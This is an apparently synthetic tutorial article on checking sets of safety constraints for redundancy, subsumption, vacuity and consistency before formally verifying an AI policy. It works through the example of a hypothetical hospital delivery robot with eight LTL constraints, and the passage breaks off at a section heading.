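# Detecting redundant, subsumed and vacuously satisfied constraints before verifying an AI policy

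## What it means to check an AI policy against many constraints

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification in every situation the specification covers, including those nobody tested. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used a verification program to check 780 neural networks that steer a small wheeled robot. Each network had a success rate of at least 96% in training, but the program found that 752 of them would, for at least one sensor reading, drive the robot forward into an obstacle although another direction was free.

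An AI system that works among people rarely has a single specification written by one author. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes care robots whose rules come from lawyers, ethicists, regulators and users, most of them without technical training. Lists built this way tend to accumulate redundant constraints, which other constraints already guarantee, and vacuous ones, which apply only to situations that never arise.

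### A hospital robot and its eight constraints

A hypothetical robot delivers medicines in a hospital. It moves in one-second steps, and its motor cannot drive it faster than 2 m/s.

Its **policy** is its decision rule, which maps what it observes to what it does. For example, given a person 1.5 m ahead, the policy might choose a speed of 0.4 m/s. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the word in the same sense, for a mapping from states to actions that a neural network usually computes. The word does not refer here to government policy or access permissions.

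A **world model** is a formal description of the environment the policy acts in, including which events can occur. The robot's world model would include the motor limit, the floor plan, and the fact that the fire alarm can sound at any step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

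A **trace** is one possible step-by-step history of the policy and its environment. In one trace, the robot drives down an empty corridor at 1.5 m/s, the alarm sounds, and two seconds later the robot has stopped.

A **constraint** is a formal statement that every trace must satisfy. Many constraints have the form "whenever A, then B", where A is the *trigger* and B the *response*. In one rule that Feng and colleagues analyse, for a robot that helps patients dress, the trigger is a request to open the curtains from a patient who is not underdressed, and the response is opening them within 30 minutes.

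Eight parties have each written one constraint for the hospital robot. In the symbols on the right, *v* is the robot's speed in metres per second, *near* means a person is within 2 m, *stop* means a stop command is active, *alarm* means the fire alarm is sounding, *lift* means the robot is in the lift, and *call* means a wheelchair user is calling the lift.

| | Author | Constraint in words | In symbols |
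|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | patients | Whenever a person is within 2 m, speed is at most 0.5 m/s. | G (near → v ≤ 0.5) |
| C2 | insurer | Whenever a person is within 2 m, speed is at most 1 m/s. | G (near → v ≤ 1) |
| C3 | nurses | Whenever a stop command is active, the robot stands still within 2 steps. | G (stop → F≤2 v = 0) |
| C4 | fire officer | Whenever the fire alarm sounds, a stop command is active in the same step. | G (alarm → stop) |
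| C5 | building manager | Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot stands still within 3 steps. | G (alarm → F≤3 v = 0) |
| C6 | wheelchair users | Whenever the robot is in the lift and a wheelchair user calls it, the robot leaves within 5 steps. | G ((lift ∧ call) → F≤5 ¬lift) |
| C7 | regulator | Speed never exceeds 3 m/s. | G (v ≤ 3) |
| C8 | staff union | Whenever speed exceeds 0.5 m/s, no person is within 2 m. | G (v > 0.5 → ¬near) |

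The policy that the hospital wants to verify has one peculiarity: it never enters the lift.

### The notation

The symbols belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about traces. Its formulas are built from simple facts, such as *alarm*, that are true or false at each step. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Two operators deal with time. X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the next step. φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from the current one up to but not including that one.

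The remaining operators are shorthand. F φ ("eventually") means that φ is true now or at some later step, and G φ ("always") means that φ is true now and at every later step. F≤k φ ("within k steps") means that φ is true now or at one of the next k steps, so F≤2 φ abbreviates φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ. "Whenever A then B" is written G (A → B), which means that at every step, if A is true then B is true. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so a step at which A is false can never break the constraint.

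Writing a constraint in symbols also makes its vague wording precise, sometimes in a way the author would not want. C3 as written requires the robot to stand still at each step with an active stop command or at one of the next two steps. A robot under a permanent stop command could therefore repeatedly move for two steps and pause for one, which is presumably not what the nurses intended.

In LTL, "v ≤ 0.5" and "v ≤ 1" are two unrelated facts, so a program that compares C1 with C2 needs a separate way to do the arithmetic that relates them. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula that is true of every system only because a variable cannot be both smaller than 5 and greater than 10.

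The following full trace satisfies all eight constraints in the table. At step 0 the robot drives at 1.5 m/s with nobody near. At step 1 the alarm sounds and a stop command becomes active, while the robot is still moving at 1.5 m/s. At step 2 the alarm and command continue and the speed is 0.7 m/s. At step 3 both end and the robot stands still. From step 4 on, a visitor waits beside the robot and nothing moves. If the robot had still been moving at 0.2 m/s at step 3 and stopped only at step 4, C3 would have failed, because the deadline for the step 1 command was step 3. C5 would still have held because it allows one more step.

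Whether a constraint holds therefore depends on what both the robot and the hospital do over time. C4 can fail whatever the policy does, because the wiring between the alarm and the robot may be faulty. If people can step out of a doorway one metre ahead of the robot, C1 fails for every policy that ever passes an open door faster than 0.5 m/s. Verification against a world model without doors would miss this failure.

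### The two kinds of program

A **satisfiability solver** is a program that finds a case that makes a formula true or proves that none exists. Given v > 1 ∧ v ≤ 0.5, it returns "unsatisfiable". To verify a property, an engineer has the solver search for a violation. Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output is supposed to stay below 7. The query is for an input that gives an output of at least 7, and the solver finds (0, 2), which gives 22. An answer of "unsatisfiable" would have proved that the output stays below 7.

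A **model checker** is a program that decides whether every trace of a system model satisfies a constraint, and gives a counterexample if not. For C3, it would return either "holds" or a trace on which a stop command is active and the robot is still rolling two steps later. Barnat and colleagues describe the standard method for LTL. The model checker negates the constraint and translates the negation into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the traces that violate the constraint. It then combines the automaton with the system model and searches the resulting graph for a cycle that the automaton accepts. If it finds one, the cycle gives a violating trace; otherwise, the constraint holds.

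### Why eight constraints cost eight runs

Each constraint has its own negation, so each needs its own search. In the annual competition for neural network verifiers, each problem instance likewise consists of one property, one network and one time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Amir and colleagues checked six properties on each of their 780 networks, which took 4,680 queries.

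An engineer can join C1 to C8 into one formula, but the program must still rule out eight kinds of violation, and in the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula. A counterexample may expose only one broken constraint, and if the run hits its time limit, all eight remain unresolved.

A single run can take a lot of computation, partly because of the network itself. Most networks that people verify consist of ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x). Each unit has two phases, active (it passes x on) and inactive (it outputs zero). Fixing the phase of every unit turns the whole question into a linear program, which computers solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact in part of its proof, which guesses all the phases and then solves the linear program. But there can be too many combinations of phases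 to try them all. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The robot of Amir and colleagues has only 32 such units, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations of phases for one decision. Their longest properties covered twelve decisions in a row, or 384 units. Solvers skip nearly all of these combinations, but the 2022 running times still grew with the number of steps. Queries usually took seconds for one step, minutes for two steps and a few hours for twelve. About 450 of the 1,560 twelve-step queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. C3, C5 and C6 span several steps, so they belong to this harder group.

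Checking time also varies from one constraint to the next on the same system. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver of that name, reports checks of ten properties on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. One property took about 110 hours in total on the 41 networks where the solver finished, and the solver timed out on four more. Another took three and a half hours for 42 networks. These are old timings from a prototype, but the same family of networks is still a benchmark in the 2026 competition, whose rules allow at most six hours in total for all the instances of a benchmark.

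Networks have grown along with the tools. The 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties checked for it concern small changes to the pixels of a single picture. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers because the benchmark's proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

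Checking a policy in its surroundings is harder still, because each decision changes what the policy observes next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present a faster method for this case in *Closing the Loop*. They name scalability as the central obstacle, because current solvers do not handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. The world model adds to the difficulty. If a hospital floor is divided into 1,000 squares, a robot and five people can be arranged on it in 10^18 ways, not counting speeds, alarms or a lift. Marzari and colleagues note that the combination of system and constraint automaton can be exponentially larger than the system alone, which makes exact proofs infeasible when the state has many dimensions or the time horizon is long.

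### What "holds" leaves out

Suppose the hospital pays for all eight runs and every one returns "holds". The robot never enters the lift, so it never has to make way for wheelchair users there, but they read that C6 holds and conclude that it does. The regulator reads that C7 holds, but a policy that picked its speeds at random would also satisfy C7, because the motor can't go faster than 2 m/s.

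Barnat and colleagues criticize model checking because a positive answer doesn't explain why the property holds. It may hold because the formula is true of every system or because the model contains a mistake. Solvers have the same weakness. A solver searches for an input that meets the trigger and violates the response, and it returns "unsatisfiable" both when the response always follows and when no input meets the trigger. Every such result also depends on the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues stress in their definition of a safety guarantee. If the world model left out calls from wheelchair users, C6 would pass for any policy.

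Two different questions are at work here, and they need different evidence.

A constraint adds nothing to the others if they *entail* it, meaning that every trace that satisfies them also satisfies it. The insurer's C2 is an obvious candidate, since the patients' C1 may already entail it. Entailment doesn't depend on the policy, so the parties can check for it before anyone has trained a network. Feng and colleagues check sets of rules in this way with only a satisfiability solver, and Barnat and colleagues designed their checks for the stage at which a project has requirements but no system yet.

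A policy's pass on a constraint is a *vacuous pass* if some part of the constraint plays no role in its holding, most often because the trigger never occurs. Some vacuous passes can be detected without examining the policy. The motor limit guarantees C7 for every policy the hospital could install, and Feng and colleagues find rules whose trigger cannot occur without breaking another rule. Only examining the policy can show that C6's trigger never occurs, because the hospital has a lift that wheelchair users call, and none of the other seven constraints keeps the robot out of it.

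## When a constraint follows from the others

The insurer's C2 follows from the patients' C1, because a robot that keeps to 0.5 m/s near people also keeps to 1 m/s. The hospital would therefore learn nothing new from a separate proof of C2. Other overlaps among the eight constraints are harder to see, because they involve different wording, several constraints at once, or a fact about the motor.

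### Four kinds of entailment

Two constraints are *equivalent* if each entails the other. C1 and C8 are equivalent, although the patients and the staff union worded them differently. C1 requires that whenever a person is near, the robot moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, and C8 requires that whenever the robot exceeds 0.5 m/s, nobody is near. Both forbid any step at which a person is near and the robot exceeds 0.5 m/s. C8 is the *contrapositive* of C1. The contrapositive of "whenever A, then B" is "whenever not B, then not A", and a statement is always equivalent to its contrapositive.

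One constraint *subsumes* another if it alone entails the other. C1 subsumes C2, but not the reverse, because a robot that passes a visitor at 0.8 m/s satisfies C2 and breaks C1. Deadlines often produce this kind of overlap. *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, gives the example of a response due within 3 time units, which subsumes the same response due within 5. A narrower trigger weakens a constraint just as a looser deadline does. Feng and colleagues show that "when A, then B within 10 minutes" subsumes "when A and P, then B within 20 minutes" for any condition P.

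C5 requires the robot to stand still within three steps of a fire alarm, and no other single constraint guarantees that. But C4 turns every alarm into a stop command, and C3 makes the robot obey stop commands within two steps, so C3 and C4 *jointly* entail C5. If the nurses relaxed the deadline in C3 from two steps to four, C5 would no longer follow.

Feng and colleagues describe the same pattern for the dressing robot and its 30-minute rule for opening the curtains. Two other rules require the robot to signal immediately when it receives a request to open them, and to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. The 30-minute rule follows from these two, but would not if the 20-minute limit were raised to 40.

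The regulator's C7 caps the speed at 3 m/s. The motor limit in the world model entails C7, but the other seven constraints do not, because none of them limits the speed when nobody is near. An entailment that depends on a fact about the world holds only while that fact is true. If the hospital fits a motor that reaches 4 m/s, the robot can break C7.

Engineers give the solver such facts as background assumptions, which are never candidates for removal. Most are too obvious to appear in a requirements document. One example is the arithmetic that links the speed limits in C1 and C2. Feng and colleagues add to every query the axiom that a measured quantity cannot have two values at the same moment.

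The background should not include facts about the policy. If an engineer added "the robot never enters the lift", C6 would follow from it, and the hospital would drop the wheelchair users' only protection because of an unverified assumption.

### The test for redundancy

A constraint r is *redundant* in a set R exactly when every trace that satisfies the other constraints in R and the background facts also satisfies r. Equivalently, no trace satisfies the other constraints, the background facts and "not r". If such a trace exists, r forbids something that the others allow. Liberatore's *Redundancy in Logic I* defines redundancy in the same way for propositional formulas, which have no notion of time, and Barnat and colleagues use the same reduction for LTL.

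To test C5, an engineer negates it:

F (alarm ∧ v ≠ 0 ∧ X v ≠ 0 ∧ X X v ≠ 0 ∧ X X X v ≠ 0)

The formula means that at some step the alarm sounds, and the robot is moving at that step and at each of the next three. The solver looks for a trace that satisfies this formula, the seven other constraints and the motor limit, but the search must fail.

1. Let t be the step at which the alarm sounds. By "not C5", the robot is moving at steps t, t+1, t+2 and t+3.
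2. By C4, a stop command is active at step t.
3. By C3, the robot stands still at step t, t+1 or t+2.
4. This contradicts the first line.

Since t could be any step, no trace satisfies the query, and C5 is redundant.

The argument depends only on C3, C4 and "not C5", and not on the lift, the motor or the people in the corridor. These three formulas are an unsatisfiable core of the query. Removing "not C5" leaves {C3, C4}, so the hospital can explain to the building manager that C5 follows from the nurses' rule and the fire officer's rule. Feng and colleagues built a tool that turns the solver's proof into a short report of this kind. It lists the redundant rule and the rules that make it redundant, and highlights the parts of each rule that the proof used.

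Solvers do not always return the smallest possible core, so an engineer may have to shrink it by removing one element at a time and solving again. The engineer can tell from the contents of the smallest core which kind of entailment is present.

| Besides "not r", the core contains | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | r is true of every trace | "whenever the alarm sounds, the alarm sounds" |
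| background facts only | the world model guarantees r | C7, by the motor limit |
| one constraint | that constraint subsumes r or is equivalent to it | C2, by C1 |
| several constraints | they jointly entail r | C5, by C3 and C4 |

A constraint can also follow from the others in several independent ways. C2 follows from C1 and, separately, from C8, but the solver returns only one core per query. Barnat and colleagues look for every minimal set of requirements that entails another requirement. In the worst case, this means testing each constraint against every subset of the others, which takes 1,024 checks for eight constraints and about 22 trillion for forty. Their algorithm skips the many subsets whose answers already follow from earlier results.

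When a constraint is not redundant, the solver returns a trace showing behaviour that dropping the constraint would permit. For C6, the trace might show the robot parked in the lift for six steps after a wheelchair user has called it, with all seven other constraints satisfied.

The test applies to the formulas, which may not match the intended requirements. An example of joint entailment from Barnat and colleagues has this problem. One requirement is, in effect, that eventually the signal p always lasts until q appears, and another is that p occurs infinitely often. As worded, these entail that q occurs infinitely often. But the paper formalises the first requirement as F (p → p U q), which a single step without p satisfies. A trace in which p holds at every other step and q never occurs satisfies both premises but not the conclusion. A solver given the printed formulas would have returned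 such a trace. Writing the first requirement as F G (p → p U q), "from some step on, whenever p holds, it lasts until q", repairs the example.

The test also assumes that the language can express "not r". In LTL, one puts ¬ in front of the formula. The real-time language of Henkel and colleagues has no general negation, so they build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate r.

### Comparing pairs or checking against the whole set

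The obvious way to look for overlaps is to compare constraints two at a time. For n constraints this takes n(n − 1) queries, because each pair must be checked in both directions. The hospital's list needs 56 queries, and a list of 300 constraints would need 89,700. Each query is small, and a positive answer identifies which constraint implies the other.

Pairwise queries that assume the motor limit show that C1 and C8 are equivalent, that each of them subsumes C2, and that C7 always holds. They miss that C5 is redundant, because C3 and C4 entail it only together. Feng and colleagues criticize earlier work on their rule language for considering only interactions between two rules. Checking triples would catch C5 but miss any constraint that needs three others to entail it.

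Checking each constraint against all the others takes n queries, so eight for the hospital and 300 for the longer list. This finds all four kinds of entailment, because a constraint that follows from one other constraint, or from the world model, also follows from the other constraints and the world model together. However, every query contains the whole set, so it can be much harder to solve than a query about a pair. Pairwise queries are therefore still useful as a fallback. If the solver can't determine whether C2 follows from the other seven constraints, a quick query showing that it follows from C1 is enough.

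### Five redundant constraints, four removals

The eight whole-set queries flag C1, C2, C5, C7 and C8 in the hospital's list as redundant. Deleting all five leaves only C3, C4 and C6, which allow a robot to drive past a patient at 1.5 m/s. The patients, the insurer and the staff union all asked for a speed limit near people, but the shortened list contains none.

All five verdicts were correct. C1 is redundant only while C8 stays, and C8 is redundant only while C1 stays, so the verdicts don't justify deleting both. A set can therefore contain five constraints that are each redundant even though only four can be deleted together.

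A *minimal equivalent subset* entails the whole set of constraints, but would no longer do so if any of its members were removed. The hospital's list has two, {C1, C3, C4, C6} and {C3, C4, C6, C8}. Liberatore, who calls them irredundant equivalent subsets, classifies the members of a formula by whether they appear in all, some or none of these subsets. C3, C4 and C6 are *necessary* because they appear in both. C2, C5 and C7 appear in neither, so Liberatore would call them *useless*. The term refers only to their logical content, not to their importance to the insurer or the regulator. C1 and C8 are *useful* but not necessary, because the hospital needs only one of them and can choose which.

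One more query, in addition to the eight, shows whether there is more than one minimal subset to choose from. The engineer checks whether the constraints that the whole-set queries did not flag entail all the rest. If they do, there is only one minimal subset, and all the flagged constraints can be removed at once. Liberatore proves this check correct. In the hospital example, C3, C4 and C6 do not entail C1, so there are at least two minimal subsets.

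The number of minimal subsets can grow quickly. A list with ten separate pairs like C1 and C8 has 2^10 = 1,024 of them, one for each way of keeping one constraint from every pair. Checking whether flagged constraints can be removed in pairs is also not enough. If a third party writes the 0.5 m/s limit in yet another form, any two of the three versions can be removed together, but removing all three loses the limit.

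### The deletion algorithm

The remedy is to delete one constraint at a time and to test each candidate against what is still there. Belov, Janota and colleagues (2012), in *On Computing Minimal Equivalent Subformulas*, describe the plainest version for propositional formulas, and it carries over to constraints on traces:

1. Put all constraints on a list of untested ones, and start an empty list of kept ones.
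2. Take one constraint c off the untested list.
3. Ask the solver for a trace that satisfies the kept constraints, the remaining untested constraints, the background facts and "not c".
4. If there is such a trace, add c to the kept list. If there is none, delete c for good.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the untested list is empty. The kept list is then a minimal equivalent subset.

On the hospital's list, in the order C1 to C8, the algorithm runs as follows.

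| Tested | Tested against | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | C2 to C8 | no trace, because of C8 | delete |
| C2 | C3 to C8 | no trace, because of C8 | delete |
| C3 | C4 to C8 | trace: the robot rolls on for three steps under a stop command | keep |
| C4 | C3, C5 to C8 | trace: an alarm sounds without a stop command | keep |
| C5 | C3, C4, C6 to C8 | no trace, because of C3 and C4 | delete |
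| C6 | C3, C4, C7, C8 | trace: the robot stays in the lift for six steps after a call | keep |
| C7 | C3, C4, C6, C8 | no trace, because of the motor limit | delete |
| C8 | C3, C4, C6 | trace: the robot passes a visitor at 1.5 m/s | keep |

The result is {C3, C4, C6, C8}. In the opposite order, the algorithm tests C8 first and deletes it, because C1 is still on the list. When it reaches C1 at the end, nothing else limits the speed near people, so it keeps C1 and returns {C1, C3, C4, C6}. Constraints tested later are more likely to survive, so an engineer can, for example, test the constraints that would take longest to verify early and the ones whose wording the hospital wants to keep late.

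The algorithm needs only one pass over the constraints. When it keeps C3, the solver has just found a trace that breaks C3 and satisfies every other constraint still present. Later deletions only remove constraints that this trace has to satisfy, so the trace still shows that C3 is needed. This argument requires a logic in which extra premises never cancel a conclusion, such as propositional logic or LTL. Liberatore points out that the usual definitions of redundancy are not equivalent in non-monotonic logics, where a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. Rules with exceptions do not raise this problem in the work of Feng and colleagues, who first turn each "unless" into an ordinary condition of the rule, so that "unless the patient is underdressed" becomes "and the patient is not underdressed".

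### Making it faster

The core that justifies deleting one constraint does not show which others can be deleted, because each query contains the negation of a different constraint and its core explains only that verdict. For example, the core for C5 contains C3 and C4 but not C6, yet the hospital still needs C6. Belov and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a formula with only three clauses. When engineers look for the source of a contradiction, by contrast, they can safely discard everything outside the core.

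They get around it with a query stating that all the constraints hold and at least one of them fails, which is contradictory by construction. If the solver can derive the contradiction using only some of the constraints on the "all hold" side, those constraints entail the entire set, and the others can be removed in one step. For a large set, however, "at least one of them fails" becomes a long list of alternatives, and the query becomes hard to solve. Belov and colleagues therefore process the set in chunks, negating only the constraints of one chunk at a time.

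We can also avoid some solver runs by modifying traces we already have. Suppose the alarm sounds at step 0 without a stop command, and the robot rolls on at 0.3 m/s until it stops at step 3. This trace violates only C4. If we add a stop command at step 0, C4 holds, but C3 fails because the robot was still moving at steps 0, 1 and 2. The other constraints still hold, so the modified trace shows that C3 is necessary too. Belov and colleagues apply this technique, which they call *model rotation*, to propositional formulas.

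The 2012 experiments ran the algorithms on 300 formulas from past solver competitions, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Plain deletion finished 144, and deletion with an improved form of model rotation finished 263. Choosing the best of four methods for each formula would have finished 285. The test set made success more likely because it included only formulas with fewer than 100,000 clauses that a solver could decide within a second. Between 20% and 50% of the clauses were redundant in about two thirds of the formulas, and more than half were redundant in the rest. But programs had generated most such clauses by translating practical problems into logic, so these percentages don't show how often people repeat each other's requirements.

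### Minimal and smallest

A minimal equivalent subset is not necessarily the smallest one. Both of the hospital's minimal subsets have four members, but suppose that the hospital's director adds a ninth constraint:

C9: Whenever a person is within 2 m, speed is at most 0.5 m/s, and whenever the fire alarm sounds, a stop command is active in the same step.

C9 combines C1 and C4 in one sentence. If the algorithm tests C9 first, it deletes C9 because C1 and C4 are still there, and the final result has four members as before. If it tests C9 last, it has already deleted C1, C4 and C8, each of which follows from C9, and the result is {C3, C6, C9}. Both results are minimal, since no member can be deleted from either, but only the one with three members is smallest.

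Finding a smallest subset is harder than finding a minimal one, and the deletion algorithm does not do it. This matters less than it may seem, because the goal is to reduce verification work, and the number of constraints is only a rough guide to that. Choosing {C3, C6, C9} shortens the list by one entry, but a verifier still has to prove both halves of C9.

Even a smallest subset may not be the shortest way to express the same content. Suppose one constraint limits the speed to 0.5 m/s near people in wheelchairs, and another sets the same limit near everyone else. Neither follows from the other, so deletion alone cannot shorten the pair, although C1 would replace both. Liberatore makes the same point with two clauses, "x or y" and "x or not y", which together are equivalent to x. Rewriting can shorten a set of constraints more than deletion can, but the number of candidate rewritings is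 very large, and the parties would have to recognise their demands in a text that none of them wrote. Deletion keeps the original wording of every remaining constraint.

### What the checks cost in different logics

How hard a redundancy check can become depends on the logic in which the parties write their constraints.

| Logic | One redundancy check, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Propositional, no time | coNP-complete |
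| LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with deadlines written as numbers | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Real-time logic over continuous time, with exact deadlines | undecidable in general |
| First-order logic | undecidable |

In propositional logic, deciding whether a constraint r follows from the others is coNP-complete. A single case that breaks r and satisfies the rest proves that r is not redundant, but nobody knows a way to give a short proof for every constraint that is redundant. Liberatore shows that checking whether an entire set is free of redundancy is NP-complete, which makes it no harder than deciding whether one given constraint is necessary. Deciding whether a minimal subset with at most k members exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so is deciding whether a particular constraint appears in at least one minimal subset. The class Σ₂ᵖ lies above NP, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest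 problems would remain difficult even for a program that got instant answers from a perfect satisfiability solver.

Checking for redundancy is much easier when no clause mentions more than two basic facts, as in "if alarm, then stop". It then takes time proportional to the number of variables times the number of clauses, according to Liberatore's *Redundancy in Logic II*.

Satisfiability of LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, a standard result from the 1980s, and checking a constraint for redundancy is just as hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. Finding a smallest subset is also in PSPACE, because a program can try one subset after another and reuse the memory, but the search may take far longer.

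Deadlines make it harder to check whether a constraint follows from the others. With one-second steps, a 30-minute deadline takes 1,800 X operators to write out. A logic that allows the number 1,800 in the formula keeps the formula short but raises the worst case to EXPSPACE, where memory use can grow exponentially. If events can happen at any moment instead of at fixed steps, and constraints can require a response exactly 3 seconds after a trigger, no program can answer every query. Allowing only intervals such as "between 2 and 3 seconds", and not exact times, makes the problem decidable again, with an EXPSPACE worst case.

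First-order logic can express statements about "every patient" or "some nurse", but it is undecidable. A systematic proof search will eventually confirm that a redundant constraint is redundant, but it may run forever on one that is not. Feng and colleagues use a first-order language over finite traces, where the reverse holds. A search through longer and longer traces will eventually find one that breaks a necessary constraint while satisfying the others, but the search is not guaranteed to end if the constraint is redundant.

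These are worst cases, and constraint sets used in practice are often easier to check. But because of them, any tool for temporal constraints needs a time limit and a policy-neutral rule for what to do when time runs out.

### When the solver runs out of time

A redundancy query can end without an answer. The algorithm should then keep the constraint, because deleting a necessary constraint is worse than keeping a redundant one. If the solver times out on C5 and the hospital keeps it, the verifier has one superfluous constraint to prove. Deleting C6 after a timeout would leave no constraint protecting wheelchair users, and a policy that blocks the lift would pass verification.

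Keeping the doubtful cases means that every deletion rests on a proof, so the final list still entails the original one. The list may no longer be minimal. Henkel and colleagues follow this principle by reporting timeouts in a separate column from the requirements that the tool proved redundant.

The same caution applies to solvers that search only traces up to a fixed length. If such a solver finds no violating trace of up to 20 steps, a longer one may still exist, so the result should count as a missing answer.

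When much depends on the result, Belov and colleagues propose checking separately at the end whether anything can satisfy all the kept constraints and break at least one of the deleted ones. For the hospital, a second solver could check C1, C2, C5 and C7 one by one against the final list {C3, C4, C6, C8} and the motor limit. These four queries would expose a faulty deletion whatever its cause, including a bug in the first solver.

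### Why consistency comes first

All of this assumes that the constraints are *consistent*, meaning that at least one trace satisfies them all. Suppose that two more parties add their wishes to the original eight:

C10 (cleaners): The robot never stands still.

C11 (technicians): The robot stands still at least once an hour, so that its sensors can recalibrate.

No trace satisfies both C10 and C11. To test whether C6 is redundant, the engineer asks the solver for a trace that satisfies all the other constraints and breaks C6. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" because the other constraints include C10 and C11, so the test classifies C6 as redundant. The test gives the same result for each constraint from C1 to C8. A contradictory set of constraints entails every statement, because no trace satisfies the set and could serve as a counterexample.

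The deletion algorithm would go on to delete all eight original constraints and return {C10, C11}. If the hospital then noticed the conflict and withdrew C10, only a rule about recalibration would remain, and all the protections for patients, staff and wheelchair users would be gone. If the list contained a second, separate contradiction, the whole-set queries would flag every constraint, because removing any one would leave at least one contradiction in place. Liberatore uses this effect in a proof, with a formula that contains several contradictory pairs, each of which is by itself a minimal equivalent subset of the formula.

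The engineer can prevent this by asking the solver, before testing for redundancy, for a trace that satisfies all the constraints together with the background facts. If one exists, it also satisfies every subset of them, so no later query can fail because of a hidden contradiction. The original eight constraints pass this check, since the trace with the alarm and the waiting visitor satisfies them all and stays below the motor limit. The query must include the background facts because a mistake in the world model can produce a contradiction, just as constraints from two parties can.

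The unsatisfiable core is a second safeguard. When r is genuinely redundant, the core contains "not r". If the core lacks the negated constraint, the other formulas contradict each other. For example, when the engineer tests C6 in the contradictory list, the core is {C10, C11}, which does not include "not C6".

Barnat and colleagues define redundancy so that only a consistent set of requirements can make another requirement redundant. C3 and C4 are therefore still a reason to delete C5, but C10 and C11, which contradict each other, are not a reason to delete C6. Their tool also looks for all the smallest contradictory groups of requirements, so the cleaners and the technicians learn that the conflict is between them.

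A consistency check does not find every conflict. Suppose one constraint requires the robot to leave the lift when a wheelchair user calls it, and another requires the robot to stay there until its delivery is complete. A trace in which no wheelchair user calls the lift can satisfy both, so the set is consistent, but the constraints conflict when a wheelchair user calls the lift before the delivery is complete.

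## How much redundancy real requirement sets contain, and when to keep it

Five of the hospital's eight constraints are redundant, but that list was invented to show every kind of overlap at once. Real requirement sets usually contain much less redundancy. In 17 of 21 sets of requirements for car systems, a tool proved fewer than 5% of the requirements redundant, but in one set it proved 23% redundant.

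Most of the numbers come from two studies published in 2024. Henkel and colleagues checked the car requirements, which engineers had translated into a formal language. Feng and colleagues checked rules that ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others had written for robots and other systems that interact with people.

### Redundancy as a question about a program

Henkel and colleagues check requirements whose deadlines run in continuous time. In a talk in September 2024, Henkel and colleagues illustrated their method with two requirements:

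- Whenever a sensor is on, a light must be on after at most 3 time units.
- Whenever a sensor is on, a light must be on after at most 5 time units.

Anyone can see that the 3-unit requirement entails the 5-unit one. The tool establishes it in four steps.

1. It translates each requirement into a *timed automaton*, a machine with a few states and one or more clocks. The machine for the 3-unit requirement has three states: "nothing due", "sensor on, light off" and "sensor off again, light still off". The clock starts at zero when the machine leaves "nothing due". The machine can stay in the other two states only until the clock shows 3, and it returns to "nothing due" when the light comes on. It can follow exactly those histories that satisfy the requirement.
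2. It adds a *sink*, a state for violations. If the light is still off when the clock has reached 3, the original machine is stuck, and the extended machine moves to the sink instead. It never leaves the sink again. The extended machine can follow any history, and it ends in the sink exactly when the history violates the requirement.
3. It switches the accepting states. A machine accepts a history if it ends in an accepting state, and at first every state except the sink is accepting. After the switch only the sink is, so the machine accepts exactly the violations. This is the *complement*, and it plays the part of "not r" in the redundancy test.
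4. It runs the machines for all the requirements side by side on the same history, and looks for a history that takes one machine to its sink while all the others stay out of theirs.

The 5-unit machine reaches its sink only if the light stays off for 5 units, and by then the 3-unit machine has been in its own sink for 2 units. No history puts the 5-unit machine in its sink without also putting the 3-unit machine in its sink, so the 5-unit requirement is redundant. The 3-unit requirement is necessary because if the light comes on after 4 units, the 3-unit machine is in its sink and the 5-unit machine is not.

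The sink works only for *safety* requirements, where any violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired later. "The light comes on eventually" cannot be violated at a definite moment, and the language that Henkel and colleagues use cannot express it. All eight hospital constraints would qualify, because each requires a response immediately or by a deadline.

Strict deadlines need extra care. Suppose the sensor must never stay on for 5 units or longer. If the machine has to leave the state "sensor on" before the clock reaches 5, it is never there when the violation occurs, so it can't reach the sink. If it may stay until the clock shows exactly 5, it can reach the sink, but it also accepts a history in which the sensor has been on for exactly 5 units, which the requirement forbids. Henkel and colleagues solve this by making the state accepting only while the clock shows less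 than 5.

One program then combines all the machines and runs in a loop. In each round, it picks a length of time, moves every clock forward by that amount, checks that each machine is still allowed to be in its current state, picks new values for the sensor and the light, and moves each machine accordingly. The program leaves these choices open, so its possible runs cover every history.

For each requirement, the program also contains an *error location*, a marked point in the code. A run can reach it only if that requirement's machine is in violation and no other machine is. A program analyser searches for a run that reaches this location. The requirement is necessary if the analyser finds one, and redundant if it proves none exists.

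A machine and its complement differ only in their accepting states, so the program needs only one copy of the machine for each requirement r. That copy serves as a premise when the tool tests the other requirements and as "not r" when it tests r. A set of 300 requirements becomes one program with 300 error locations, where a simpler design would need 300 programs.

### What the car requirements contained

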